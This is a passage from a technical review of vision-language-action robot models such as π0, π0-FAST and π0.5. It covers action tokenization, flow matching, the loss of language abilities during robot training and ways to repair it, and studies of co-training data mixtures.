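Part of the trouble is the number of tokens. A two-armed robot folding shirts needs 14 values 50 times a second, or 700 tokens for each second of movement. OpenVLA generated about six commands a second, each seven tokens long. At that rate, generating one second of folding would take about 17 seconds.

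The tokens also become too easy to predict as the command rate rises. Suppose a joint sweeps through its whole range in two seconds. At 5 commands a second, its position moves by about 26 bins between commands, and at 50 commands a second by fewer than 3. At the higher rate, a network can reach a low loss by repeating the previous token, without learning where the movement is going. Pertsch and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to draw a smooth curve through four given points. They varied only the number of sampled steps, from 25 to 800. Error rose steeply with the sampling rate, until the network copied its first value. On real robots, policies with binned tokens made no progress on clearing tables at 20 commands a second or on folding shirts at 50.

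Running slowly can also make a policy fail more often, even when its predictions are accurate. *OpenVLA* reports that storing the model's weights at 8-bit precision left its predictions on recorded data about as accurate, but slowed it to 1.2 commands a second on one graphics card, and its success rate fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. At 4-bit precision, the model ran at 3 commands a second and succeeded 71.9% of the time. The paper concludes that the delay at 8-bit precision changed how the robot moved compared with its training data.

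### Action chunks

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced action chunks to limit the build-up of errors in delicate tasks, such as slotting in a battery. A policy that outputs chunks makes fewer separate decisions in a task, so it has fewer chances to drift from the situations in its training data.

*π₀* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) generates actions in chunks of 50. At 50 commands a second, the robot carries out the first 25 in half a second, and then the model computes a new chunk from new images. A five-minute task has 15,000 time steps, but the model computes only 600 chunks. The robot does not react to anything new while it carries out each set of 25 actions.

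### Sampling one route instead of averaging two

If half the demonstrators steer a gripper round the left of an obstacle and half round the right, a network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the recorded actions, which leads straight into the obstacle. Binned tokens avoid this for any single value, because the network can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each and the program picks one. But if the policy picks separately at every time step, it may alternate between the two routes. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, give this risk as a reason to sample whole sequences of actions. In their example, the policy learned both ways round a block and kept to one in each attempt.

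Flow matching, the method in π0, also samples whole sequences. During training, a program takes a recorded action chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

Aᵗ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded chunk. The network v receives the mixture, τ and the observation o, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the chunk:

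loss = E[ ‖v(Aᵗ, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖² ]

*Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) gives the same loss in general form. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their rule for generating actions works only with the opposite sign.) To produce a movement, the program starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step δ in the predicted direction:

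new value = old value + δ × v

A case with a single number shows why this does not end at the average. Let −1 mean passing the obstacle on the left and +1 on the right, with half the demonstrations at each. A perfectly trained network would then predict v = (m − x) / (1 − τ) for a mixture x. Here m is the average of the two demonstrated actions, weighted by how likely each is to have produced that mixture. For standard normal noise, m = tanh(τx / (1 − τ)²). Starting from a noise value of 0.6 and taking four steps of 0.25 gives:

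| τ | Value x | Expected action m | Direction v | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.000 | −0.600 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.197 | −0.337 | 0.366 |
| 0.50 | 0.366 | 0.624 | +0.516 | 0.495 |
| 0.75 | 0.495 | 1.000 | +2.020 | 1.000 |

In the first row the value is pure noise, so both routes are equally likely and the best guess is the middle. As τ grows, a positive value becomes much more likely to have come from +1, so the direction reverses and points toward +1. From −0.6, the same steps lead to −1. The network still learns an average, but it averages the directions at each point, and late in the process only one route is plausible there. π0 takes ten steps instead of four and moves all the numbers in a chunk together, so the whole chunk can follow one route.

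This standard account of why sampling helps may explain less than roboticists assumed. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) gave plain regression the same network designs as flow matching and compared the two on 28 benchmarks. Regression did about as well on most of them, including one in which both methods were used to fine-tune π0. Flow matching had a clear advantage only on a few tasks that needed high precision. Even in situations chosen for their ambiguity, flow matching's samples formed a single cluster, and replacing each sample with the average of 64 samples lowered success by only two to four percentage points. Pan and colleagues attribute flow matching's advantage to refining an answer in several steps, with noise added during training.

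One of their tests used new data from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. Flow matching still did better, by 72% to 64%, but its lead was smaller than with the original human demonstrations, where it was 78% to 58%. Variation between demonstrators may therefore explain some of its advantage. The benchmarks are also much narrower than π0's data, which came from many tasks and robots. In that data, one observation may well allow several different next moves.

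### Inside π0

π0's backbone is PaliGemma, an open Google VLM with 3 billion parameters. Black and colleagues chose it partly for its small size, which helps with real-time control. They added an action expert of about 300 million parameters, which started from random weights.

The backbone and the expert form a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In each layer, an attention step lets every position in the sequence collect information from other positions, and a second step then processes each position separately. In π0, the positions for images and words use the backbone's weights, while those for the robot's joint state and the noisy actions use the expert's. The two parts interact only through attention.

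The sequence has three blocks, and a position can attend to its own block and to earlier ones, but not to later ones:

| Block | Weights | Can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | backbone | images and instruction |
| Joint state | action expert | the above, and joint state |
| 50 noisy actions | action expert | everything, including one another |

The backbone therefore receives only the kinds of input used in its earlier training. This arrangement also saves time. The images, instruction and joint state do not change during the ten flow-matching steps, so the program processes them once and stores the results, and only the small expert runs ten times. On a consumer graphics card, encoding the images takes 14 milliseconds, processing the rest of the observation takes 32, and the ten steps together take 27. This total of 73 milliseconds produces a full second of movement on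 the fastest robots.

### Broad pretraining, selective post-training

Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of demonstrations on seven robot configurations, covering 68 tasks. Tasks are defined broadly, so clearing a table counts as one task whatever dishes and rubbish are on it. Open datasets, including Open X-Embodiment and DROID, made up 9.1% of the training mixture. The mixture contained no web images or text, so π0 was fine-tuned on robot data rather than co-trained.

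Laundry tasks were over-represented, so the team weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples. A combination with 100 times as much data as another then counts about 7 times as much. Every action has 18 numbers, so robots with fewer joints fill the unused places with zeros. The recordings carry the name of the task and labels for segments of about two seconds.

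After this pretraining, Black and colleagues fine-tuned the model for each task on selected, consistent demonstrations, using 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. They compare the two stages to the training of chatbots. They reason that skilled demonstrators rarely drop a shirt, so a policy trained only on their best work has few examples of how to pick one up again. The larger, messier dataset contains such recoveries, while the selected data teaches fluent movement. Combining the two addresses the weakness of imitation that Ross and colleagues had analysed, though without their remedy of having an expert correct the learner's own attempts.

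### What the comparisons measured

Straight after pretraining, π0 folded shirts and cleared simple tables almost perfectly. Black and colleagues compared it with OpenVLA and with Octo, an open 93-million-parameter policy that generates actions by diffusion, after training both on π0's data. π0 scored well above both on all five test tasks, each attempted ten times. π0 had trained for 700,000 steps, OpenVLA for 160,000 and Octo for 320,000, but a copy of π0 stopped at 160,000 steps also beat both.

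π0-small, which has only 470 million parameters and no VLM backbone, also outputs chunks by flow matching, and it outperformed the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA. For dexterous work, the form of the output apparently mattered more than web knowledge. Later work on OpenVLA supports this. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaced OpenVLA's token output with a small network that produces continuous values. According to Kadam and Parsa, that change, together with action chunks and generating all the values in parallel, raised OpenVLA's average score on the simulated LIBERO benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1% and its speed 26-fold. The new network uses regression without sampling, which fits the findings of Pan and colleagues.

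The VLM backbone made more difference to how well the model followed instructions. When a person broke a job into short commands, such as which object to pick up next, π0 followed them much more accurately than π0-small and completed more of the job. π0-small did no better overall with these commands than without them. But π0-small is also a much smaller model, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from web pretraining and how much from size, as Black and colleagues acknowledge.

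With both stages of training, π0 earned more than half the available points on every task in a set of long ones, including assembling a cardboard box and packing eggs. The scoring gives partial credit, so a robot that correctly clears 6 of 12 objects gets 0.5. Some of the tasks took up to 20 minutes, and a separate VLM supplied intermediate commands for some of them. Pretraining on the broad mixture helped most on the hardest tasks.

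### FAST: making tokens work again

In January 2025, Pertsch and colleagues, mostly from the same company, showed that a VLA could do this kind of work with tokens after all. Their encoding, FAST, compresses each chunk before the model learns to predict it. FAST uses the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, to rewrite a series of values as a sum of slow and fast waves, and smooth movements need only a few slow waves.

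If four successive values for one joint are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their discrete cosine transform, with the usual scaling, is 0.30, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. FAST multiplies these by 10 and rounds them to 3, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps gives 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.28, so the two nonzero numbers preserve nearly all of the movement. In a real action chunk, most of the rounded numbers are zero. FAST lists the numbers for the slowest waves of all joints first, so the model predicts the overall shape of the movement before its details. Byte-pair encoding, which language models use to merge common letter sequences into tokens, then merges common runs of numbers.

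One second of shirt folding shrinks from 700 tokens to 53, and one second of clearing a table from 140 to 28. The count stays near 30 per arm across most control rates. Each token now carries new information, so copying the previous one no longer gives a low loss.

Pertsch and colleagues trained π0's backbone to predict these tokens, without the action expert. The resulting model, π0-FAST, matched the original π0 on its test tasks, including laundry, and took one-fifth of the computing time to train. After training on DROID, it could also open cupboards and move objects in buildings that were not in its training data, on three university campuses.

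But π0-FAST is slow. It needs about 750 milliseconds to produce a second of movement, compared with about 100 for π0 in the same test, because it generates 30 to 60 tokens one at a time and runs the full backbone for each. The delay did little harm with objects that stay still, but Driess, Springenberg and colleagues found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that π0-FAST performed worse at delicate and dynamic tasks. Researchers have since developed other compressed tokens, and *ActionPiece* (2026) reviews several that learn the compression from data instead of using fixed waves. Kadam and Parsa, though, call the flow-matching expert the current default in the most advanced systems.

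### Which weights produce the movement

In RT-2, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, the layers that learned to complete sentences also compute the tokens that move the gripper, so every training step on robot data directly changes the weights that hold language knowledge. In π0, the action expert produces the movement, and the backbone holds what the model learned from web images and text.

That separation is incomplete because the expert draws on the backbone at every layer, and training also adjusts the backbone to make it more useful to the expert. π0's loss covers only the action chunk, so nothing in it preserves the backbone's ability to answer questions. The published model outputs no text.

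Early evidence suggests that using separate weights for actions can make a model worse at following language. In the DROID tests, Pertsch and colleagues found that π0 often ignored the instruction, while π0-FAST followed it more closely. Driess and colleagues describe a similar case, in which π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish. They presume this happens because the action expert starts from random weights, so the corrections it passes back during training disrupt the backbone. Their own design trains the backbone on action tokens, which use the same kind of loss as words, and blocks the expert's corrections from reaching it.

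## Lost language abilities and their repair

Asking a finished VLA questions about pictures is a direct way to look for damage to its backbone. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested two small open VLMs from Alibaba's Qwen family this way while training them on robot trajectories. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% on POPE, a test that asks whether a named object appears in an image. After training on robot data alone, it scored 0.04%. Scores also fell steeply on three broader tests of visual understanding.

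Yu and colleagues then tried the usual remedy, co-training, by mixing in one general question about images for every robot example. The scores still fell steeply, and the team concludes that co-training reduces catastrophic forgetting but does not eliminate it. Other groups report better results from co-training, and the disagreement depends partly on what these tests measure.

### What a score near zero measures

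POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, and half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that guessed would get about half right. If the reported score is plain accuracy, 0.04% means the model almost never gave a usable answer. If the score is F1, a model that answered "no" to everything would also score zero. In both cases the model has stopped answering properly, which is different from failing to see the object.

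In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) asked π0.5 to describe scenes. It produced "Wood Wood Wood", "Robot Bot Bot" and strings that were not words. Some fragments fit the picture, such as "Kitchen pan" for a kitchen. The model could apparently still recognise some of what it saw but could no longer build a sentence. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the PaliGemma backbone scored 53.8%, π0-FAST 9.9% and π0.5 8.2%.

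Scores also depend on how testers treat unusable replies. *ChatVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenVLA at zero on all 13 of its benchmarks, including the exam questions of MMMU. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same model 26.3% on MMMU and its backbone 35.0%. Most MMMU questions are multiple choice, so 26.3% is about what guessing would score. The two teams probably scored the same kind of unusable reply differently.

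### Forgotten or only out of reach

Zhou and colleagues argue that much of the forgetting is "spurious", meaning that the knowledge is still in the network but robot training has broken its link to the text output. They trained Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter VLM, on three datasets, using an existing design that can both write text and generate movements by diffusion.

The model trained only on robot trajectories scored zero on all six benchmarks in this comparison. A second version, trained on trajectories accompanied by short written reasoning about the task built from similar templates, regained part of its ability to answer general questions. A third version was trained on robot data and ordinary image-text pairs in a three-to-one ratio. It kept the most language ability but was much worse at controlling the robot.

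DiffusionVLA is trained on robot data with templated reasoning text, which could hardly have taught it anything about the wider world. It scored 294 out of 1,000 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, while Qwen2-VL had scored 809. The remaining skill almost certainly came from pretraining, because the text on a sign or receipt is hard to guess and sentences about a robot's next step don't teach reading.

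But this experiment doesn't quite test recovery, because the model with templates wrote text throughout its robot training. The templates may have preserved the skill rather than restored it. The model also scored far below the original model. On MMStar, a multiple-choice test, it scored 21.1%, which is no better than guessing.

Zhou and colleagues then built ChatVLA to recover the remaining lost abilities. It trains first on robot data with reasoning, then on robot data and image-text pairs together. The two kinds of data share attention layers but have separate feed-forward layers, which come after attention. ChatVLA scored 47.2% on MMStar, close to Qwen2-VL's 48.0%. It fell further short of Qwen2-VL on reading text in photographs (71.2% against 79.7%) and on questions about charts (59.9% against 73.5%).

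ChatVLA is good evidence that one network can both converse and control a robot, but weaker evidence that the knowledge survived in the overwritten weights. The model could have relearned some skills from the image-text pairs in the later training stage. Also, if the first stage sent robot data only through the robot layers, as the design implies, the layers for image-text data were not overwritten during that stage.

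A cleaner test would take a VLA trained only on robot data and teach it to answer questions on one narrow subject, such as the colours of blocks. If it could then also answer questions about animals or flags, it must have kept that knowledge throughout. On present evidence, these models lost less knowledge than their near-zero scores suggest, although they probably did lose some.

### Shielding the backbone from the action expert

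Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence called their repair "knowledge insulation." They found that freezing the backbone and training only the action expert, the simplest way to protect the backbone, can reduce a robot's performance to 0%. An ordinary VLM has never trained on robot data, and its internal representations leave out much of what the action expert needs. The backbone therefore has to learn about movement from a source other than the action expert.

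In knowledge insulation, that source is FAST tokens. Each robot example trains the backbone to predict these tokens and the expert to produce the same movement by flow matching. The total adds the usual next-token loss to π0's flow-matching loss:

total loss = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens) + α × ‖v(Aᵗ, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The sum includes words as well as action tokens, so captioned web images can go into the same mixture. The program switches off the flow-matching loss for those examples. The number α sets the balance between the two losses.

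To keep the flow-matching loss from changing the backbone, the team altered the attention layers through which the expert reads it. In these layers, each position computes a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a position's query with the keys of other positions to decide how much of each of their values to collect. Using a for the expert and b for the backbone, the expert's half of the layer becomes:

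(P_ab, P_aa) = softmax( Q_a · sg(K_b)ᵀ , Q_a · K_aᵀ )

collected information = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

Softmax turns the comparison scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The operator sg, for stop-gradient, leaves a number unchanged when the network runs but treats it as a constant when weight updates are calculated. The expert can therefore read everything in the backbone, but its errors never alter the backbone's weights. Each loss now trains its own set of weights, so the team could set α to 1.

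The model also blocks attention between the FAST tokens and the continuous actions, presumably because it could otherwise use either one to predict the other. After training, the robot uses only the fast expert, without the FAST tokens.

In tests on real robots, with ten attempts per task, the insulated model did best at putting named household items into a drawer in rooms it had never seen. The same model without the stop-gradient had trouble following the instruction. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach a similar level at clearing a table. Insulation adds about 20% to the computation for each step, but the model learns fast enough that training takes less computation overall.

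A model that generated continuous movements with the backbone's own weights, and so had very few new parameters, followed instructions better than π0. This also supports the suspicion that an expert starting from random weights causes the harm. Adding web data to the training mixture improved instruction following too, most of all in models without the stop-gradient. Web data and the stop-gradient therefore seem to prevent some of the same damage.

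Driess and colleagues measured how well robots followed instructions, not how well the model answered questions. π0-FAST, which has no action expert, follows instructions well but could barely answer a question about a photograph in tests by Aissi and colleagues. Training on action tokens alone is therefore enough to ruin a model's ability to converse, and a stop-gradient does not prevent this. If a model trained with a stop-gradient can still converse, the web data in its training mixture is probably the reason.

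### Describing movements in words

Hancock and colleagues tried to make the robot data more like the text a VLM was trained on. Their model, VLM2VLA, describes each movement in ordinary language and numbers, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres. They used Google's Gemini model to split recordings from the Bridge dataset into short steps. Each step was given a subtask, a rough plan such as "move down and slightly forward", and a list of distances written as text.

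Before any robot training, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 backbone already gave these descriptions a much higher probability than it gave to rare tokens standing for the same movements. The team reasoned that a small adjustment to the weights would be enough, so they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each matrix.

VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of Gemma's score on each of 12 benchmarks, without web data in its training. It scored 42.7% on MMMU, compared with Gemma's 46.0%, and 78.4% on reading documents, compared with Gemma's 80.6%.

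The model seems to have kept its language abilities mostly because of the small correction, not the wording. In a control experiment, the team replaced the digits in the movements with Gemma's ten least likely tokens and trained in the same way. This version kept its language abilities about as well as VLM2VLA and scored higher on 5 of the 12 benchmarks. Its one large loss was on questions about charts, where it fell from 55.1% to 41.8%.

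The wording mattered more in robot trials. Over more than 800 real trials, VLM2VLA did about as well as OpenVLA on simple, familiar tasks and much better on some unfamiliar ones. One task was to lift the object that sat above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of trials and the control version in 30%. Both could still answer questions about images, so keeping that ability doesn't guarantee that a model will use its knowledge when controlling a robot.

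VLM2VLA is too slow for most work, typically taking 6.1 seconds to generate one set of movements. It could shift the gripper but not rotate it, and it relied on a separate Gemini model to check whether each step had succeeded. Hancock and colleagues have shown that a VLM can learn simple control with little forgetting, but they have not yet shown that this method works for harder tasks such as folding laundry.

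### Limiting how far each part may drift

In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let every part of the backbone change but hold some parts closer to their original weights. They first froze different parts of a small VLA and tested it in SimplerEnv, a robot simulator. With nothing frozen, it succeeded on 8.9% of tasks with unfamiliar objects or surroundings. Freezing the image encoder that captures depth and shape raised this to 33.6%. Freezing the language layers lowered it to 1.2%, because the model could no longer adapt its output to movement.

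MAPS replaces freezing with a pull towards the original weights, which weakens from the first image layers to the last language layers. For part k of n, the strength is

λₖ = λ_max × (1 − (k − 1) / (n − 1))

The pull toward the original weights acts only when the gradient indicates that a part has already drifted too far. It then shortens the part's distance from those weights by the fraction λₖr, where λₖ is the strength of the pull and r is the share of that distance added in the latest step. If the latest step increased the distance from 2.0 to 2.5, r is 0.2. A strength of 1 then brings the distance back to 2.0, a strength of 0.5 brings it to 2.25, and a strength of 0 leaves it at 2.5.

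With this schedule, the simulated robot succeeded on 35.8% of the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 13.6% when the pull was equally strong everywhere. On a real arm, MAPS raised success from 40% to 72.5% on four familiar tasks and from 22.5% to 52.5% on unfamiliar versions of them, such as a Red Bull can in place of a Coke can. Each of these real-arm percentages comes from only 40 attempts. The gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model. On one set of simulated tasks, no model succeeded more than 7% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, with or without MAPS.

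Huang and colleagues evaluate their method by robot task success. There is little reason to expect it to preserve a model's ability to converse, because it protects the image encoders most and leaves the last language layers free to change. A model could still perceive depth but produce repetitive text such as "Wood Wood Wood".

### Keeping or restoring the original weights

Yu and colleagues address forgetting in TwinBrainVLA by running two copies of the original VLM side by side. One stays frozen, while the other trains on robot data and guides an action expert. At each layer, the trained copy can attend to the frozen one, with a stop-gradient between them. The frozen copy answers questions exactly as well as the original VLM because its weights don't change.

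Access to this copy also improved control. In SimplerEnv, TwinBrainVLA built from Qwen3-VL succeeded 64.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a single trained copy and 58.8% when both copies were trained. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, since a single model with 8 billion parameters, about as many as the two copies together, reached 56.3%. However, TwinBrainVLA requires running a second VLM. The single copy's 55.2% also shows that a model can control an arm tolerably well after losing nearly all its ability to answer questions.

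Aissi and colleagues fold the original weights back into a finished VLA. For each weight matrix, they subtract the VLM's weights from the VLA's, which gives the total change made by robot training. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites this change as a sum of simple components ordered from largest to smallest. The merged matrix is

W = W_VLM + Σ αₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

where σₖ is the size of component k, and uₖ and vₖ give its direction. If every coefficient αₖ is 0, the result is the original VLM, and if every one is 1, it is the VLA. The team trained only these coefficients, about 380,000 of them for a model with 3 billion parameters, which took three hours on one chip. The training rewarded coefficients that kept the merged model's captions close to the VLM's and its movements close to the VLA's.

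For π0.5, merging raised the VQAv2 score from 8.2% to 48.7%, near PaliGemma's 53.8%. Success rates on three sets of simulated tasks changed little, from 88%, 90% and 96% to 89%, 88% and 93%. Merging worked less well for π0-FAST, whose VQAv2 score rose only to 28.9% and whose robot success rates fell by eight or nine points. A plain average of the two models' weights scored 21.7% on VQAv2 and never completed a robot task.

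Because merging puts the old weights back, it can't show whether π0.5 still held its old knowledge. The 200 largest components of the change that robot training made to π0.5's weights received a coefficient of zero on average, so the merged model discarded them, but it kept most of the smaller ones. Much of the change was therefore unnecessary for the tested tasks. All the robot tests were in simulation, and performance dropped more on harder kitchen tasks, with success at opening a fridge falling from 71% to 65%.

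### Whether co-training protects language

The published results on co-training conflict, but the researchers did not all test the same thing.

| Model | Mixture or training order | Language afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, tested by Yu and colleagues | robot data and image questions, 1:1 | steep decline |
| Qwen2-VL, tested by Zhou and colleagues | robot data and image-text pairs, 3:1 | smallest loss of three datasets |
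| ChatVLA, from Zhou and colleagues | robot data first, then both, with separate layers | 47.2% on MMStar (48.0% before) |
| π0.5, tested by Aissi and colleagues | robot, web and text data | 8.2% on VQAv2 (53.8% before) |
| MolmoAct, tested by Hancock and colleagues | robot data and image-text data | 58.7% on documents, 2.0% on diagrams |

MolmoAct, an open co-trained VLA with 7 billion parameters, read documents and charts fairly well but scored only 2.0% on a multiple-choice test about diagrams. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to answer in the expected format. Co-training may preserve only the kinds of reply included in the training mixture.

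These results show that co-training does not reliably preserve a VLM's abilities. They do not show that it is useless, since ChatVLA's second stage is itself a form of co-training. The outcome probably depends on the share and variety of the web data, whether both kinds of data train the same weights, and the order of training. Model size may also matter, since PaLM-E lost far less of its language ability at 562 billion parameters than at 12 billion, and most of the models here have between 2 and 7 billion. None of these comparisons varies one factor while holding the others fixed, so they do not show which data mixture would be enough to preserve the VLM's abilities.

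### Losing a behaviour without gaining an aim

A loss like π0's covers only actions, so any update that improves the predicted movements can also change the model's answers in any direction. If a model that used to describe photographs now only moves an arm, this is a simpler explanation than that it has acquired a new purpose.

The merging experiment fits this account, because restoring π0.5's ability to converse barely changed its success in the main tests. If a new aim had both stopped it from conversing and driven its movements, restoring conversation would probably have disturbed those movements. The experiment did not measure aims directly, and a VLA might still acquire goals from its demonstrations, but lost abilities are not evidence that it has. The same caution applies if a VLA stops refusing dangerous instructions.

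## What transfers between web data, robots and human video

Roboticists mostly judge a training mixture by how often the robot succeeds. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2025, did well by that measure even though it answered questions about photographs poorly. It could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

π0.5 was trained on only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework, from about 100 homes. These recordings supplied 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other kinds of robot, written labels and the web, so π0.5 is a large test of whether such data can make up for a shortage of recordings from mobile robots.

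### A written subtask before each movement

Given an instruction such as "put away the dishes", π0.5 first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates one second of movement to carry it out. SayCan and PaLM-E divided the work in a similar way but left the movement to separate policies. In π0.5 one model does both, and *π0.5* writes its output as a product of two probabilities:

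π(actions, subtask | observation, instruction) = π(subtask | observation, instruction) × π(actions | observation, subtask)

The instruction does not appear in the last factor, so it can affect the movement only through the subtask. If a user asks the robot to put the dishes away quietly and the model writes "pick up the plate", the part that generates the movement has no information about the request to be quiet.

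This division lets the two steps learn from different data. An arm bolted to a table can provide examples of grasping a plate, while a captioned photograph can help the model recognise a drying rack. Physical Intelligence also had people label the subtasks in its robot recordings. Late in training, the company added "verbal instruction" data, in which people guided a trained robot through household jobs one command at a time. The model learned to predict those commands.

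For the first 280,000 training steps, the model predicted only tokens, including FAST tokens for movement. The company then added the action expert and trained for another 80,000 steps. In this second stage, it dropped the laboratory recordings and kept only successful episodes that came from robots in homes and were under a certain length.

### Unseen homes and missing data

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes on tasks such as putting dishes in the sink and laundry in a basket. Most tasks took two to five minutes. The robots attempted each task ten times, and the scores included partial credit. π0.5 did well in all three homes, with scores similar to those in the mock rooms that the company used for its comparisons.

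One comparison varied the number of homes in the mobile robots' data from 3 to 104. Each model trained on the same number of unique samples, so any difference came from the variety of homes rather than the amount of data. Performance generally rose with the number of homes. The model trained on 104 homes did about as well as one that had also trained on recordings from the test rooms. But this worked only when training included the other data sources. A model trained on mobile-robot recordings alone did much worse, even when those recordings came from the test rooms.

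The company also retrained the full model with one source removed at a time. In one test, the robot had to pick up a named object and put it in the right place. The table gives the percentages from the company's announcement, also titled *π0.5*.

| Training data | Familiar objects: chose the right one | Familiar objects: succeeded | Unfamiliar objects: chose the right one | Unfamiliar objects: succeeded |
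|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| No web data | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| No fixed arms in homes | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

The full model did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, so the unfamiliar set was probably easier in other ways. Comparisons within a column are therefore more reliable than comparisons between columns.

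Removing web data had almost no effect on success with familiar objects but cut success with unfamiliar ones by 20 points. On the longer cleaning tasks, the effect of removing it was not statistically significant. Robot data mattered much more. Data from the fixed arms had a large effect, which could come from either the different kind of robot or the many homes where the arms had worked. The laboratory data covered other robots and tasks without that variety of homes, and removing it also clearly hurt performance.

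The label "no web data" is slightly misleading, because every version started from a VLM already trained on web data. The comparison therefore measures the value of continuing to train on web data. RT-2's comparison with a network trained from random weights is better evidence for the value of the original pretraining.

The subtask labels may have helped π0.5 more than the web data did. Physical Intelligence trained an improved π0 on the same robot recordings, using FAST tokens and flow matching but no subtask labels or web data. π0.5 clearly outperformed it in the mock homes. Removing only the web data from π0.5's training made no significant difference there, so the labels plausibly explain the gap, although the two kinds of data might also work better together.

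### Five kinds of added data

π0.5's ablations (versions retrained with a part removed) cover one company's mixture. At the Toyota Research Institute, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, ran a broader comparison. They trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. Their data came to about 4,000 hours of robot and human manipulation and 50 million image-text samples.

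All the policies used a 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 backbone and learned to control a pair of Franka arms from 523 hours of recordings. The team added other data in one of three ways: alongside the Franka recordings in a single phase, in only the first of two phases, or in both phases. It tested each policy on 13 simulated tasks from the training data and 8 new ones. The new tasks used familiar objects but required something different, such as putting only the red food in a container.

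| Added data | Effect on unseen tasks and instructions | Most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | improved both | in both phases |
| Written descriptions of the Franka recordings | improved both | in the first phase |
| Recordings from 12 other robot setups | improved both | in the first phase |
| Human video with written descriptions | improved both | in both phases |
| Human video turned into action codes | helped unseen tasks when robot data was scarce | in the first phase |
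| Action tokens for robot movements | no significant gain overall | – |

None of these additions significantly changed success on the 13 familiar tasks. In π0.5, web data likewise made no significant difference with familiar objects. The earlier comparison of RT-2 with RT-1 showed the same pattern, so it has now held in three quite different systems.

The three most useful additions all paired text with images: the image questions, the descriptions of human video and GPT-5's descriptions of the Franka recordings. The last is surprising, because the policy already learns the movements described from the recordings themselves. Lin and colleagues suggest that the descriptions help the model connect words with movements early in training. GPT-5's descriptions helped more than simple scripted ones, which listed changes in the gripper's position and left out the objects.

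The image questions came from two datasets made for robotics, which train a model to point at objects and reason about where things are. The study therefore shows that well-chosen images and text can help a robot, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary web pages would.

Combining the useful kinds of data gave further gains. The final policy succeeded on 72.6% of attempts at the unseen simulated tasks and completed 69.4% of the work in instruction-following tests on the real arms. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned it on three long tasks, including packing a string bag, with 200 demonstrations of each. It completed 90.2% of the work, much more than a policy pretrained only on the Franka recordings. That policy often failed at precise steps such as fitting a cap onto a bottle. The final policy's precision might come partly from the 1,150 hours of recordings from other robots that it had also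 trained on.

One result seems to conflict with the design of π0.5. Policies trained to describe the next movement before generating it did no better than policies that had learned to write the descriptions but skipped them when controlling the robot, and some did worse. The simulated tasks were short, though, and their goals were clear from the scene. Cleaning a kitchen takes many steps, and a description of where the gripper will move over the next second and a half doesn't help the robot decide which step comes next.

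### Why action tokens did not help

In Toyota's tests, training the backbone to predict FAST tokens lowered success on unseen tasks. π0.5 and knowledge insulation, the method of shielding the backbone from the action expert, both train the backbone this way, so the result raises some doubt about that choice.

Lin and colleagues think the cause is that FAST tokens preserve nearly every detail of a movement. To predict them, the backbone has to learn precise motor commands, perhaps instead of features that would carry over to other tasks. The team also tried a much more compressed encoding, with eight tokens per action chunk and 32 possible values for each token. It did slightly better on unseen tasks and slightly worse when the scene looked different, but the gain disappeared in a comparison with more data and computation.

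The amount and variety of robot data may explain part of the disagreement. In a follow-up experiment, the team trained the backbone on image questions and FAST tokens together, then fine-tuned it on continuous movements. Tokens from many robots gave significantly better results than tokens from the Franka arms alone, but neither beat a backbone trained without tokens. Lin and colleagues accept that the method might work with much larger robot datasets, and Physical Intelligence had several times as much data.

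The two groups also tested the tokens under different conditions. In knowledge insulation, the backbone could learn about robot movements only from the tokens. In Toyota's design, it apparently learned from the continuous movements as well, so the tokens may have had little to add.

### When image and text data make no difference

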